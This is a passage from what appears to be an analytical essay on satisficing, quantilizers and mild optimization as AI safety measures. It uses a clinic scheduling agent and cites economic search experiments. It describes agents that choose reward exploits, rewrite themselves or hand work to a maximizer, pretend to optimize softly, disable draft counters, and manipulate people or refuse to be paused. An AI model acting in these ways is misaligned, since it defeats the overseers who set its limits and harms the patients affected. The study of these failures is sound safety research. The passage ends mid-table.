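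In their work, typical rewards also varied greatly from one prompt to another, so a fixed threshold could be easy to reach for some prompts and nearly out of reach for others. A satisficer keeps drawing until a draft meets the threshold, however hard the task is. Suppose the clinic's agent moves to a hospital where only one honest draft in a thousand reaches 90, while exploits are as common as before. It will now make about 500 drafts before choosing one, and half of its choices will be exploits. Best-of-10 would have chosen an exploit about one time in 100.

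A quantilizer avoids this because its designer fixes q and lets the threshold vary with the task. Kalayci and colleagues did something similar for different reasons. They used the 99th percentile of each prompt's rewards as their standard of quality. A designer who prefers a fixed threshold could limit the number of drafts and have the agent ask for help if none of them meets it.

### A satisficer in name

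*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method it describes as "satisficing alignment" and traces to Simon. The designer chooses one primary objective, such as helpfulness, and sets thresholds for the others, such as harmlessness. The method then maximizes the primary objective, less a penalty for moving away from the original model, while keeping the others above their thresholds on average. Unlike Simon's house seller, SITAlign has no stopping point for helpfulness, so a more helpful answer always scores higher if the penalty is the same.

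The rationale for the thresholds comes from a preliminary experiment, in which the researchers sampled answers from a small language model and sorted them by harmlessness score, on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers scoring −12 or above to be harmless, so raising the score further seemed to have little benefit. In the main experiments, SITAlign met the harmlessness threshold and beat an earlier method on helpfulness by 22.3 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4.

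But the pressure on helpfulness depends mainly on the size of the penalty. Suppose, as a simplification, that the method chose among whole answers with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the thresholds had no effect. With a penalty weight of 0.2, it would exert about 0.65 nats of pressure, less than best-of-5. With a weight of 0.02, it would exert about 2.9 nats, about the same as best-of-50. Both versions would be "satisficing" in the paper's sense. If the helpfulness score has exploits, the second version is much more likely to choose them, and a threshold on harmlessness will help only with exploits that the harmlessness score detects.

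### Where the pressure enters

So far the agent has selected only once, at the end, from drafts produced without using the score. Taylor's bound depends entirely on those drafts. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, while careful selection by a bad standard might find the rotten apple. But the survey also asks where a trusted heap would come from, and how anybody would estimate its expected harm. It warns that q is tempting to keep adjusting, because each change seems to improve performance, and that failure may come suddenly.

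Jeremy Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests basing how hard an agent optimizes on how reliable its proxy objective has proved in ordinary cases. The agent would optimize harder only when it had good evidence that the proxy would stay reliable. Such evidence can be very conservative. Gillen cites a theoretical guarantee that a program for reading handwritten digits would misread at most about 16 percent of them, when its true error rate was around 1.8 percent. An agent relying on guarantees like this would be much less useful than it could safely be, and Gillen admits that people would be tempted to bypass the limit.

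The proof that a satisficer is a quantilizer also requires independent draws. Many agents instead write a draft, look at its score, and revise it. Such an agent may look at only five plans, but the fifth may be one that the base distribution would almost never have produced, so the number of drafts no longer limits the pressure on the stated objective.

A similar thing happens when an agent makes a series of decisions. With q = 0.2, any single plan can become at most 5 times as likely, but a particular sequence of five plans can become 5<sup>5</sup>, or 3,125, times as likely. If each plan does its harm separately, the total expected harm still rises by a factor of 5 at most, but expected harm that comes from the combination can rise by a factor of up to 3,125. For example, five small changes to the clinic's booking rules might each be harmless and together make it impossible for some patients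 to get an appointment. One answer is to apply q to the whole series at once, although complete series of plans are harder to draw and score than single plans.

An agent can also put pressure on the objective while producing its candidates. Arbital notes that at many steps in an agent's thinking, it would be just as easy to take the highest-ranking idea as to take a random good one. Suppose the clinic's agent sketches 100 outlines before each draft, scores them with the same program, and writes up the best. Nearly every draft will now reach 90, so the satisficer will almost always accept the first one. Choosing the best of 100 outlines still exerts about 3.6 nats of pressure, which a count of drafts would leave out, and nearly one choice in ten will be an exploit.

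Training raises the same problem on a larger scale. Kalayci and colleagues distinguish between steering a model as it runs and fine-tuning it, which changes the model itself so that high-reward answers become more likely. The two are often combined. Beirami and colleagues mention that the developers of Llama 2 used best-of-n answers as examples for further training. Suppose the clinic's supplier trained the agent this way, using the clinic's own scoring program, until a typical draft resembled the best of 50 from the original model. About one draft in 20 would now be an exploit. If the clinic then added a satisficer with q = 0.2, nearly one choice in four could be an exploit.

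The clinic would calculate a pressure of 1.61 nats and a multiplier of 5, and both figures would be correct relative to the trained model. But the stated objective helped to shape the trained model, so that model isn't a base distribution. Relative to the original model, exploits have become up to 50 × 5 = 250 times as likely. A lenient threshold at the end doesn't reverse the earlier selection. It would have been safer to use a lenient threshold during training too, or to train on a different score.

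Training doesn't have to apply heavy pressure. The usual method, like SITAlign, penalizes a model for moving away from the original, and developers can estimate how far it has moved. It is harder to tell what a trained agent does internally. Gillen suggests training agents to optimize softly, but warns that such an agent might learn to pretend to do so while optimizing harder. Its designers would then not know how many plans it had considered, even if they counted every draft it showed them.

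## The view that low pressure does not last

An agent that does little searching itself can still cause something else to search extensively. One of the clinic's drafts might be to install a program that scores every possible plan, then carry out the plan with the highest score. The forecast for this draft is close to 100, so it passes a threshold of 90. The satisficer may accept it after looking at only three drafts, but the clinic still ends up with the maximizer's plan. An agent that can edit its own code could get the same result by deleting the instruction to stop at 90.

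### Armstrong's argument

In 2011 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that we should expect satisficers to do this. His satisficer applies its threshold to expected scores. If it gets one point per paperclip and its threshold is 9, it can stop once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten paperclips. It doesn't make more or keep recounting the ones it has.

Armstrong compared two agents that are alike except that one maximizes U and the other satisfices:

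E(U | the agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U | the agent satisfices U)

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. The expected score is therefore at least as high with a maximizer as with a satisficer, unless somebody punishes agents for being maximizers. Suppose a satisficer could meet its threshold by following a complicated strategy. If its code is simple to rewrite, it could meet the threshold more easily by turning itself into a maximizer. Armstrong concluded that without very well-designed rules against such moves, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

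The inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer will meet the threshold whenever remaining a satisficer would. But a satisficer doesn't rank the options that meet the threshold. If remaining a satisficer gives an expected 9.2 paperclips and becoming a maximizer gives 14, both are good enough, and the agent takes whichever it finds first. To conclude that it will become a maximizer, Armstrong needs the further premise that easy options come up first. This is plausible for an agent that understands its own code and looks for the easiest way to finish a job, but much less plausible for one that draws ordinary plans for a clinic and rarely comes across a plan that involves rewriting itself.

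One of Armstrong's readers thought of a case in which the satisficer does have a reason to become a maximizer. Sally, whose threshold is an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her threshold, so her expected result is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below it. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets the threshold, so Sally turns herself into a maximizer before the toss.

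The example works only for thresholds above 8.5 and no higher than 9. At 8.5 or below, Sally can stay as she is, and above 9 nothing she does will be good enough. Even at 9, she could raise her threshold to 10 for just the second half of the show, which would make her refuse the first offer without becoming a maximizer in general.

The example also assumes that Sally cannot commit herself in advance. If she could choose a plan before the toss and commit to it, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite anything. Armstrong thought this helped his case, because a satisficer that chooses whole plans would already behave like a maximizer. But it does so here only because 9 is the most anyone can expect from this game. With a threshold of 8.5, accepting and refusing the first offer would both be acceptable plans. The example is therefore a good argument against setting a threshold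 close to the best achievable result, but a weaker one against low thresholds.

### Consistent but not stable

To describe the general problem, Yudkowsky calls a way of making decisions *reflectively consistent* if an agent that uses it can approve of building another agent that uses it, and *reflectively stable* if the agent will approve only of successors that use it. The LessWrong entry *reflective stability* gives the example of an agent that cares only about paperclips, whose goal is stable because it would build only other agents that care about paperclips.

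Satisficing is consistent but not stable. A satisficer can approve of a satisficing successor because it will probably meet the threshold, but it can approve of a maximizer for the same reason. Yudkowsky points out on Arbital that the threshold permits extreme successors, as it does extreme plans, but requires neither.

The same indifference can make a satisficer wasteful. In the related Arbital entry *Other-izing*, Yudkowsky considers an agent that will accept any policy with an expected score of at least 0.95. If the agent has a policy worth 0.98, it could swap that policy for a worthless one about 3 percent of the time and still meet its threshold. He would like a rule that avoids both this waste and the drift towards maximizing, and that an agent with limited computing power could follow, but he lists finding one as an open problem. One candidate is a *meliorizer*, which keeps its current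 policy until it finds a better one, but it might decide that becoming a maximizer was an improvement.

Preventing an agent from editing its own code would not be enough, because it could still build another agent. Yudkowsky remarks that a sufficiently advanced human intelligence would eventually get lazy and build an AI to do its work, since that takes only limited effort. He doesn't want this to count as mild optimization, however little effort it takes the first agent. It is hard to define what such an agent may build, because even a thermostat steers part of the world towards a particular state. He makes an exception for agents that use only fixed, known, non-maximizing algorithms at every step and build nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

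### The deliberation cost as a target

An agent with a fixed threshold has no preference between building a maximizer and searching by itself, provided that both would meet the threshold. An agent that optimizes the whole decision problem is different, because it gains whenever its deliberation costs fall. Suppose the clinic's agent can choose among four ways of finding a plan:

| Way of finding a plan | Average score | Cost charged to the agent | Score minus cost | Chance of an exploit |
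|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone at half a point per draft, stop at 90 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 1% |
| Search alone at 0.02 points per draft, stop at 98 | 99 | 1 | 98 | 5% |
| Have another program take the best of 1,000, charged as one draft | almost 100 | 0.5 | 99.4 | 63% |
| Have another program take the best of 1,000, charged in full | almost 100 | 500 | −400 | 63% |

All four meet a fixed threshold of 90 on average, so a satisficer that looks only at expected scores could accept any of them, even the last. The agent that optimizes the whole problem will never choose the last, but it will choose the third if it can, because delegating takes little deliberation and the far greater pressure applied by the other program does not affect its choice.

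The agent also has a reason to reduce the cost of its drafts. The expected net value of a search equals its optimal threshold, so cutting the cost of a draft from half a point to 0.02 points raises the value of each search from 90 to 98. The agent would give up as much as 8 points for this reduction if it had one plan to make, and up to 800 points if it had a hundred. For small reductions, the gain is the saving per draft multiplied by the expected number of drafts, so saving a tenth of a point per draft is worth about a point when the agent expects to make ten.

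Two agents that earlier looked identical can behave quite differently once they can change the cost of drafting or have another program do it. One has a threshold of 90 written into it, which somebody else derived from the cost, so it gains nothing when the cost falls. The other is told to maximize U minus half a point per draft, so it has a reason to look for ways to reduce the cost.

The clinic would welcome some of those ways, such as a faster method of drafting plans. But the deliberation cost that somebody has assigned to the agent is itself a proxy. The agent could reduce it by running its drafts on another department's computers or by turning off the program that counts them. Adding its contractors' work to that cost would remove the incentive to delegate in the third row, but only if the clinic could find all the contractors and measure what they did.

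A fixed threshold gives an agent a reason to get help only when it can't meet the threshold by itself. The hospital agent needs about 500 drafts on average to find an acceptable plan, so if it could produce only 100, its chance of finding one would be less than one in five. If a more powerful program would almost certainly find one, and the agent judges ways of working by their chance of success, it has the same reason as the optimizer to delegate.

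### Flat and falling objectives

One reply is that Armstrong's satisficer has the wrong objective. Its score still rises with the number of paperclips, though it is indifferent to increases in expected score above 9. The designer could instead make the objective flat above the target, so that nine paperclips and nine billion are equally good.

Capping the objective does rule out some reckless gambles. Suppose a plan has one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of producing 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips and otherwise produces none. Its expected output is ten paperclips, so it meets a threshold of nine expected paperclips. An agent whose objective is capped at nine would value the plan at almost nothing and would much rather make nine paperclips.

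But an agent that maximizes a capped objective will still put great effort into becoming more certain of reaching the cap, as the agent with the pink car did. According to Arbital, the agent will use all the energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a slightly better one that takes one more unit of energy. When capping the objective was proposed, Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, so it has no need to become one.

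A gentler version values each additional gain less than the one before. A discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, compares quantilizers with a proposal for AI systems that are risk-averse in this way. Such an agent can be an ordinary maximizer of expected utility, which helps with stability because it would normally want its successors to have the same attitude to risk. If it valued results by their square roots, for example, it would prefer a certain 30 points to an even chance of 0 or 100. But when it knows what each plan will score, it ranks the plans just as a risk-neutral agent would, so it would still choose the clinic's exploit, which scores 100, over a plan that scores 95.

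The designer could also make high scores count against a plan. A *doubly bounded* satisficer has an upper limit as well as a lower one, and might accept only plans that score between 90 and 95. The upper limit gives the clinic's agent a positive reason not to carry out a maximizer's plan, which would score close to 100. It would also rule out every exploit in the clinic's example, because they all score 100. The band accepts one draft in twenty, so it is about as selective as stopping at 95, which would choose an exploit 2 percent of the time.

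The protection fails if an exploit scores within the accepted range. A plan that struck off just enough names to score 92 would pass. The agent would reject a program that maximizes U, but it might accept one that maximizes the chance of U landing between 90 and 95. Nothing in that goal would keep the program's search light. The program might take extraordinary steps to ensure that the score was 92.5 and that nobody interfered with it.

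### Limiting optimization power, and the quantilizer

If heavy optimization is the problem, a designer might limit it directly, no matter which agent does the optimizing. *Defining a limited satisficer*, a later post by Armstrong, suggests that an AI should build a measure of optimization power that does not refer to any particular goal, and then keep itself low on that measure. It also suggests testing the AI by giving it imaginary destructive powers that it could use without giving anything up, and seeing whether it would use them.

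These suggestions are not yet a finished design. An agent could keep its own score low on such a measure by giving the work to a powerful successor, so the measure would have to include everything the agent sets in motion. Arbital includes the same requirement, and would also count optimizers that arise inside an agent by accident. Such a measure has the considerable advantage that nobody has to specify the clinic's intended objective to use it. But it would be another proxy, and an agent with a strong reason to get around it might look for optimization that it does not detect.

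The quantilizer, which picks an action at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, needs no separate measure to discourage it from building a maximizer. According to MIRI, building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution gives that action a very low probability, a quantilizer will rarely take it, even when the maximizer would score better.

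A satisficer that draws independently from the base distribution has the same protection, because it makes the same choices. Suppose one in 10,000 of the clinic's drafts hands the job to a maximizer. With q = 0.1, the agent will choose to delegate about one time in 1,000. Armstrong's conclusion therefore doesn't apply to this satisficer in the way it applies to one that searches every possible policy for the easiest.

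The protection is weaker over a long series of choices, because the clinic may be unable to undo the delegation. If the agent makes 1,000 choices, it has a 63 percent chance of delegating at least once, compared with about 10 percent for an agent that always took its first draft. A single delegation ends the period of low pressure if the maximizer then takes over the clinic's planning. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and this accumulating risk is one way repetition can hurt them.

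The outcome also depends heavily on how unusual delegation is. If clinic managers often use powerful optimization software, one draft in fifty might propose delegating to it, and an agent with q = 0.1 could choose such a draft one time in five. The designer could remove these drafts only by recognizing them. Training a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to the discussion at Forethought.

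### Aspirations instead of thresholds

A different proposal is to give the agent a target that it should neither fall short of nor exceed. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, calls such a target an *aspiration*. Its agents are supposed to bring some measure to a particular value or range, such as between zero and two degrees of global warming. The team rejects satisficing because a satisficer still has an objective for which more is better.

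In the simplest version, the expected total of the measure has to equal a given target. The agent uses a model of its task to work out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each situation. It then picks one action that would tend to undershoot the target and one that would tend to overshoot it, and randomizes between them so that the average meets the target. After seeing what happens, it adjusts the target for the next step. SatisfIA includes a proof that the expected total will equal the original target if the model is correct and that target is achievable.

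For example, suppose an agent can buy either one or two packs of three apples, and its aspiration is four apples. It can buy one pack with a probability of two thirds and two packs with a probability of one third. It will get either three or six apples, but four on average.

This agent has a reason to reject a successor that maximizes apples, because the successor would bring home six. A satisficer that wanted at least four would have accepted it. But an aspiration for an average still permits extreme methods. The agent could build an apple maximizer with a probability of two thirds and stay at home otherwise, which also gives an average of four. SatisfIA discusses a more alarming example, in which an agent meant to restore the preindustrial climate gets exactly the right average temperature by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

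The team therefore relies on how the agent chooses its actions. Many more policies meet an aspiration than maximize an objective, so a designer can choose among them for safety. But rules meant to keep the agent moderate can lead to extreme actions. In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. A rule meant to keep its later targets moderate made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. A rule against extreme daily changes made it do nothing for four days, so it needed extreme harvests at the end. SatisfIA recommends that the agent use such rules only as soft criteria and continue to choose partly at random.

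Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extended the method to several measures. A shopper might aspire to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent never has to combine fruit and money into a single score. Its expected results will fall within the permitted set if something in that set is achievable and the agent has a correct model of a finite task in which no situation can recur.

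Their work also includes a mild counterexample to the idea that satisficers drift towards maximizing. If the permitted range runs from a minimum to the best achievable result, the agent starts out as a satisficer. But the algorithm may narrow the range during the task, and the top of the new range can fall below the best result still achievable. The agent then has to avoid maximizing, even though its original instructions permitted it.

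This answer to Armstrong has two limitations. First, with a single measure, the agent needs to know the highest and lowest results it could achieve, so it computes what a maximizer and a minimizer would do before choosing something in between. This is harmless if the agent never carries out those extreme actions, and SatisfIA assumes that people write the decision algorithm rather than letting it emerge from training, which excludes agents that consist of one large neural network. Second, the proofs don't cover agents that get somebody else to maximize. SatisfIA acknowledges that it would need an extra rule against causing other agents to maximize, which it considered outside the project's scope in 2024.

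Heitzig's more recent paper with Potham, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), takes a different approach. It proposes an agent that increases people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have, without needing to know their actual goals. Somebody who can choose with certainty among eight goals has three bits of power, and goals that they are less certain to achieve or that take longer count for less. The agent combines the power of different people, giving more weight to those who have little, and *softly maximizes* the long-term total, choosing actions at random but favouring those that lead to more power for people.

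How strongly the design favours these actions depends on a number, β, that the designer sets. When the results are certain, an action that leads to one more bit of long-term power is 2<sup>β</sup> times as likely as the alternative. With β = 1 it is twice as likely, and with β = 10 it is 1,024 times as likely, which is close to ordinary maximization. The design therefore replaces the objective more than it limits the pressure. It also departs from SatisfIA's first working hypothesis, that a highly capable AI must not try to maximize any function of the state of the world.

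The new objective may be a better one to put under pressure. Heitzig and Potham argue that it gives the agent reasons to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, without separate rules for each. But *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a forerunner of their paper, found that such an agent might manipulate what people believe and sometimes refuse to be paused. An agent that refused to be paused could also prevent its designers from lowering β.

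## Whether optimality over the whole problem says anything about pressure

Suppose the clinic's agent can't rewrite itself or hand its work to another program. The agent may then maximize U minus deliberation costs, as in the reduction, and still be mild, as in the pressure view. The clinic can learn something about safety from the reduction only if an agent must exert a particular amount of pressure to optimize the whole decision problem.

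### Four agents

Optimality over the whole problem doesn't necessarily indicate how much pressure an agent puts on the stated objective. The four agents below draw plans from the same base distribution but differ in their deliberation cost per plan and in when they stop drawing.

| Cost of a draft, in points | Rule | Score minus cost | Best possible at that cost | Pressure in nats | Chance of an exploit |
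|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Stop at 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.25% |
| 0.006 | Stop at 99 | 99 | 99 | 4.5 | 9% |
| 0.5 | Stop at 50 | 74 | 90 | 0.7 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | Best of 1,000 | −400 | 90 | 5.9 | 63% |

The agents that stop at 60 and at 99 are both optimal for their deliberation costs, which are high for the first and very low for the second. The second is about 36 times as likely to choose an exploit. The agent that stops at 50 sets its threshold too low and gives up 16 points, but it exerts slightly less pressure than the optimal agent that stops at 60. The agent that writes 1,000 drafts regardless of the deliberation cost does worst by its own measure and is also the most dangerous.

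The equation for the optimal threshold can also be solved for the cost, so for any threshold R there is a cost, E[max(z − R, 0)], at which R is optimal. For example, a threshold of 70 is optimal when a draft costs about 4.5 points. Knowing only that a satisficer is optimal therefore doesn't rule out any threshold, or the pressure that goes with it.

A defender of the reduction could reply that economists usually also know the cost and the distribution of scores, from which they can calculate the threshold and then the pressure. This is true and useful, but most of the information about pressure then comes from the cost. The calculation also assumes that the agent is exactly optimal. If each draft costs half a point, every threshold from 80 to 95 gives a result within three points of the best. Over the same range, the chance of an exploit rises from 0.5 to 2 percent, so one agent can be four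 times as dangerous as another that does equally well, even when both are close to optimal and the cost is known.

The argument that satisficing adds no safety is therefore right only about which kinds of harm are possible. Maximizers of U minus costs differ greatly in how likely they are to do harm, as the agents that stop at 60 and 99 show. The two agents compared in the argument, one with a threshold of 90 and one told to maximize U minus half a point per draft, exert the same pressure and are equally safe as long as a draft costs half a point.

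### Maximizers by definition

An easier way to turn a satisficer into a maximizer, without involving search costs, is to give every plan that scores at least 90 a utility of 1 and every other plan 0. The satisficer always gets 1, the highest possible utility, so it maximizes utility.

Simon proposed a two-valued function of this kind as a simplification of the economists' model. Artinger and colleagues point out that this function is equivalent to a 1968 model in which a person wants only to avoid bankruptcy. Maximizing the chance of staying solvent is the same as maximizing the average of a function that is 1 for solvency and 0 for bankruptcy.

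A satisficer with any threshold can be recast as a maximizer this way. So can an agent that takes its first draft without looking at the score, since we can give every plan a utility of 1. That agent exerts no pressure, so being a maximizer in this sense can't be what makes an agent dangerous. The recasting also doesn't show how an agent searches. If every plan that scores 90 or more has a utility of 1, an agent can get the maximum by stopping at the first such plan or by taking the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans, but the highest-scoring plan is far more likely to be an exploit.

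Economists have had a similar argument about their own models. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, discusses a model of health and income that Gary Becker had counted as a success for utility maximization. The model's inventor admitted that variants of it could explain any correlation between the two variables. Conlisk complained that economists often start from a finding and then look for a utility function that fits it.

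An agent built to pursue the two-valued function might go to great lengths to make a utility of 1 slightly more certain, like Yudkowsky's agent with the pink car. But the recasting only describes what a satisficer has chosen, and doesn't give it this motive.

Economists who study search usually predict that a chooser's threshold will have a particular value, which depends on the cost of searching and the distribution of options. Unlike the recasting, this prediction could be false.

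### Testing the theory on students

Dean, whose proof for the car buyer appeared earlier, tested this claim with Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin in an experiment published in 2011. They gave students at New York University lists of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was an amount of money, written in words as a series of additions and subtractions. Simple options had three operations and complex ones had seven, so working out an option's value took some effort. The average was about $4, and few options were worth more than $15. The students saw a graph of the distribution beforehand, so they had the information the theory requires.

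A student's final choice reveals little about her threshold. If she takes an option worth $12, her threshold could have been $12 or as low as $2. In the main experiment, students could therefore change their selection at any time during a two-minute round, and their pay depended on what they had selected at a random moment that they learned only afterwards. This gave them a reason to always keep the best option they had found so far selected. The researchers collected data on 1,066 lists from 76 students.

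Most of the students behaved like satisficers. For 68 of them, each new selection was worth more than the last far more consistently than random switching would produce, as expected if they evaluated options one at a time. Students who found a valuable option immediately also tended to stop early, which suggests that they were not just searching for a set time. The researchers estimated one threshold for each type of list, and these thresholds correctly described between 78 and 90 percent of the decisions to stop or continue, compared with half for random stopping.

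| Options in the list | Threshold for simple options | Threshold for complex options |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

But the thresholds rose with the length of the list, even though in theory the optimal threshold doesn't depend on the number of options, as with the car buyer. The thresholds for simple options would both be optimal only if evaluating an option cost more than 35 cents in a list of 10 but about 8 cents in a list of 40.

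The difference in pressure is also large. About 9 percent of the distribution is worth at least $9.54, and about 2 percent is worth at least $15.54. An economist who had measured the students' costs on short lists and relied on the theory would have badly mispredicted how selective they would be on long ones.

As a round went on, it became more likely that the moment that counted had already passed, so further searching was less likely to affect a student's pay. The best threshold therefore falls over the two minutes, but the researchers found no evidence that the students' thresholds did. A constant threshold conflicted with 24 percent of the relevant observations, and a falling one with 32 percent.

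Some results did fit the theory. Thresholds were lower for complex options at every list length, which makes sense if harder sums take more effort. The researchers also ran a version without the random moment, in which only the final choice counted, so searching was more worthwhile. As the theory predicts, thresholds were lower in the main experiment than in this version for four of the six types of list, although only two of these differences were statistically significant.

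So the students seem to have responded to costs without calculating the best response. Dean and his colleagues suggest that the students may have used a rule of thumb, as Simon originally proposed. In everyday life, people seldom know how good the options are likely to be, and looking at more of a long list helps them find out. The students may have kept this habit in the laboratory, where they didn't need it.

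Optimizers can reasonably reply to results of this kind that people improve with practice. Artinger and colleagues cite several studies in which people who could learn from experience came close to the optimal stopping rule. Conlisk accepts this but thinks the argument also works against optimizers, because learning needs frequent repetition, good feedback and stable conditions. A young person planning her working life has none of these, but an AI agent that writes thousands of plans for the same clinic and sees a score for each one has all three. The reduction might therefore describe such an agent better than it describes students.

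### What it takes to find the optimal threshold

Practice helps because an optimal threshold is much harder to find than to use. Simon raised this objection to his own calculation for the house seller, who would need almost complete information about the probabilities of later offers to find the threshold.

Mistakes about these probabilities can affect safety as well as results. Suppose the clinic's agent stops at 90 because it assumes that honest drafts score up to 100, but on a new task they never score more than 80, so only exploits can pass. With the right distribution, the agent would have stopped at about 71, and about one choice in a hundred would have been an exploit.

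Artinger and colleagues conclude from Simon's objection that optimization sets the standard for a good decision only under *risk*, when the chooser knows every option, every possible outcome and all the probabilities. Under *uncertainty*, nobody can list all the outcomes. Other problems, like chess, are well defined but too large to solve. Leonard Savage, who provided the axioms for a standard version of expected utility theory, didn't want people to apply it in either case. One of his examples was planning a picnic, where something may happen that nobody had thought of.

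People can compare rules by their results even without an optimum to aim at, and simple rules often do surprisingly well. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that nearly all the used-car dealers they studied started with a high price and cut it at regular intervals until the car sold. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competitors cut their prices sooner. Their rule suited local conditions, although they hadn't derived it from a model of the market.

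The clinic's problem involves both risk and uncertainty. The scores on U can be a matter of risk, because the agent can produce many drafts and see how their scores are distributed. It may then be able to find an optimal or very nearly optimal threshold. The plans' effects on patients are a matter of uncertainty, because some of the exploits are plans that nobody has imagined. The reduction can therefore be true of U even when there is no known optimum for V.

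Finding the threshold also takes deliberation, which is how the regress mentioned earlier begins. Schmidtz gives an example in *Rationality within Reason* (1992). Someone shopping for toothpaste could try to stop at the exact point where trying another brand is no longer worth the trouble. But she would have to search for that point, and she might need to know how likely she is to find a better brand, which probably isn't worth finding out for toothpaste.

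The same is true of the clinic's agent if it has only one plan to choose. It would lose 10 points by writing twenty drafts just to estimate the distribution, but less than 3 by guessing a threshold of 80 or 95 instead of the optimal 90.

Conlisk sets out the resulting regress formally. Let P be the original problem, such as which plan to choose, and let F be the operation of adding the cost of solving a problem to the problem itself. F(P) is then the whole decision problem. But F(P) is also costly to solve, and including that cost gives F(F(P)), and so on without end. Economists who stop at F(P) assume that somebody who can't solve P perfectly can solve F(P) perfectly, even though F(P) is often more complicated.

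Conlisk still thinks economists should usually stop there, because the later problems are too convoluted to describe anyone's behaviour. He would justify this mainly as a practical compromise. Repetition might eventually lead people to the right amount of deliberation, but only if that amount stays the same from one problem to the next.

The philosophers' reply to the regress, in *We Are Optimizers*, was that satisficers face it too. The economist Barton Lipman has a more ambitious answer. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), he imagines somebody who can have either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The rules determine the prize, but the chooser can't tell what it is without a difficult calculation.

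Lipman treats the prize as uncertain and adds the calculation to the list of options. The chooser may not know how hard the calculation is, so Lipman also adds ways of finding that out, then ways of choosing among those, and so on. He proves that the list eventually stops growing, although this may take more than an ordinary infinite sequence of steps. The final list contains every way the chooser could improve her judgement, along with her impression of how good each one is. Lipman argues that we can then assume she takes the option that seems best to her, since it would be hard to explain why she would do anything else.

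So a limited agent can optimize without contradiction. But the proof doesn't show how to construct the list, and it takes the chooser's impressions as given, even if they are mistaken. If the clinic's agent wrongly believes that drafting uses no resources, it may write a thousand drafts and still count as choosing optimally. Lipman acknowledges that economists have to add assumptions about these impressions before they can predict anything. Without such assumptions, an agent can be optimal in his sense while putting almost any amount of pressure on the stated objective, much as in the recasting with ones and zeros.

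His proof also hasn't ended the discussion among philosophers. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) offers a new explanation of why it can be rational to stop the regress at some point, and Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022) still treats the regress as a paradox that needs a solution.

### Finding out which threshold an agent has

Optimizers can set aside most of these objections by saying that an agent need only behave as if it had calculated the optimal threshold. Schmidtz thinks this misses a difference between satisficers and "subtle" optimizers. A satisficer stops because she has found something good enough, while a subtle optimizer stops because she thinks the chance of finding something better is no longer worth the effort of looking. They may stop at the same point, but they rely on different information to decide.

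Schmidtz agrees that people often have good reason to satisfice about small things, to leave time for everything else. But he denies that satisficing is just a subtle kind of optimizing, because people often don't make the calculations optimizing requires, and couldn't if they tried.

The difference in information gives the clinic a way to test its agent. A satisficer with a fixed threshold needs only the score of the latest draft, so changing anything else shouldn't affect when it stops. An agent with a cost-derived threshold should respond to changes in cost and in the distribution of scores. A quantilizer has a fixed acceptance rate, so it should respond to the distribution but not to the cost. If all three agents start by stopping at 90, they should react as follows:

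| Change | Fixed threshold | Cost-derived threshold | Fixed acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft costs 2 points instead of half a point | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Every draft scores 10 points more | 90 | 100 | 100 |

The clinic needs to make both changes, because either one alone leaves two of the three agents looking alike. It could also vary the number of drafts available. None of the three agents should respond to that, so an agent whose threshold rises with the number of drafts may be following a rule of thumb like the students'.

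For all these tests, the clinic needs a complete record of the drafts and their scores, in order. A plan accepted with a score of 97 shows only that the agent's threshold was no higher than 97. The drafts it rejected are more informative. If it regularly rejects plans that score 89 and accepts plans that score 91, its threshold must be about 90. The record has to contain the scores the agent itself used and include any drafts it discarded privately.

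The clinic can read the stopping rule if programmers wrote it, but a trained agent may have no such rule to read, which makes the tests more important. The clinic could also hide the cost from the agent. If the agent then stops at different scores, it must have been using the cost, whatever reasons it gives. If the agent tries to reduce the cost of drafts even though it could easily meet its threshold anyway, that would be further evidence that the threshold is derived from the cost.

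Even a threshold that looks fixed in all these tests may change with the cost over a longer period. The supplier might have trained the agent with a charge for every draft, so that it learned to stop at 90 and kept doing so when the charge changed. Retraining it with a lower charge would then raise the threshold. Or a manager might recalculate and reset the threshold whenever the price of computing changes. To find out, the clinic would have to compare successive versions of the agent and check what a draft cost when each was trained or configured.

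## What cheaper deliberation and higher stakes do to the threshold

An agent with a cost-derived threshold becomes more selective whenever the cost of deliberation falls, even if nobody changes its instructions. In the earlier example, where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the searcher's threshold of 1 − √(2c) shows how quickly the pressure on the stated objective grows as the cost c falls.

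| Cost of a draw | Threshold | Draws, on average | Pressure in bits | Total cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
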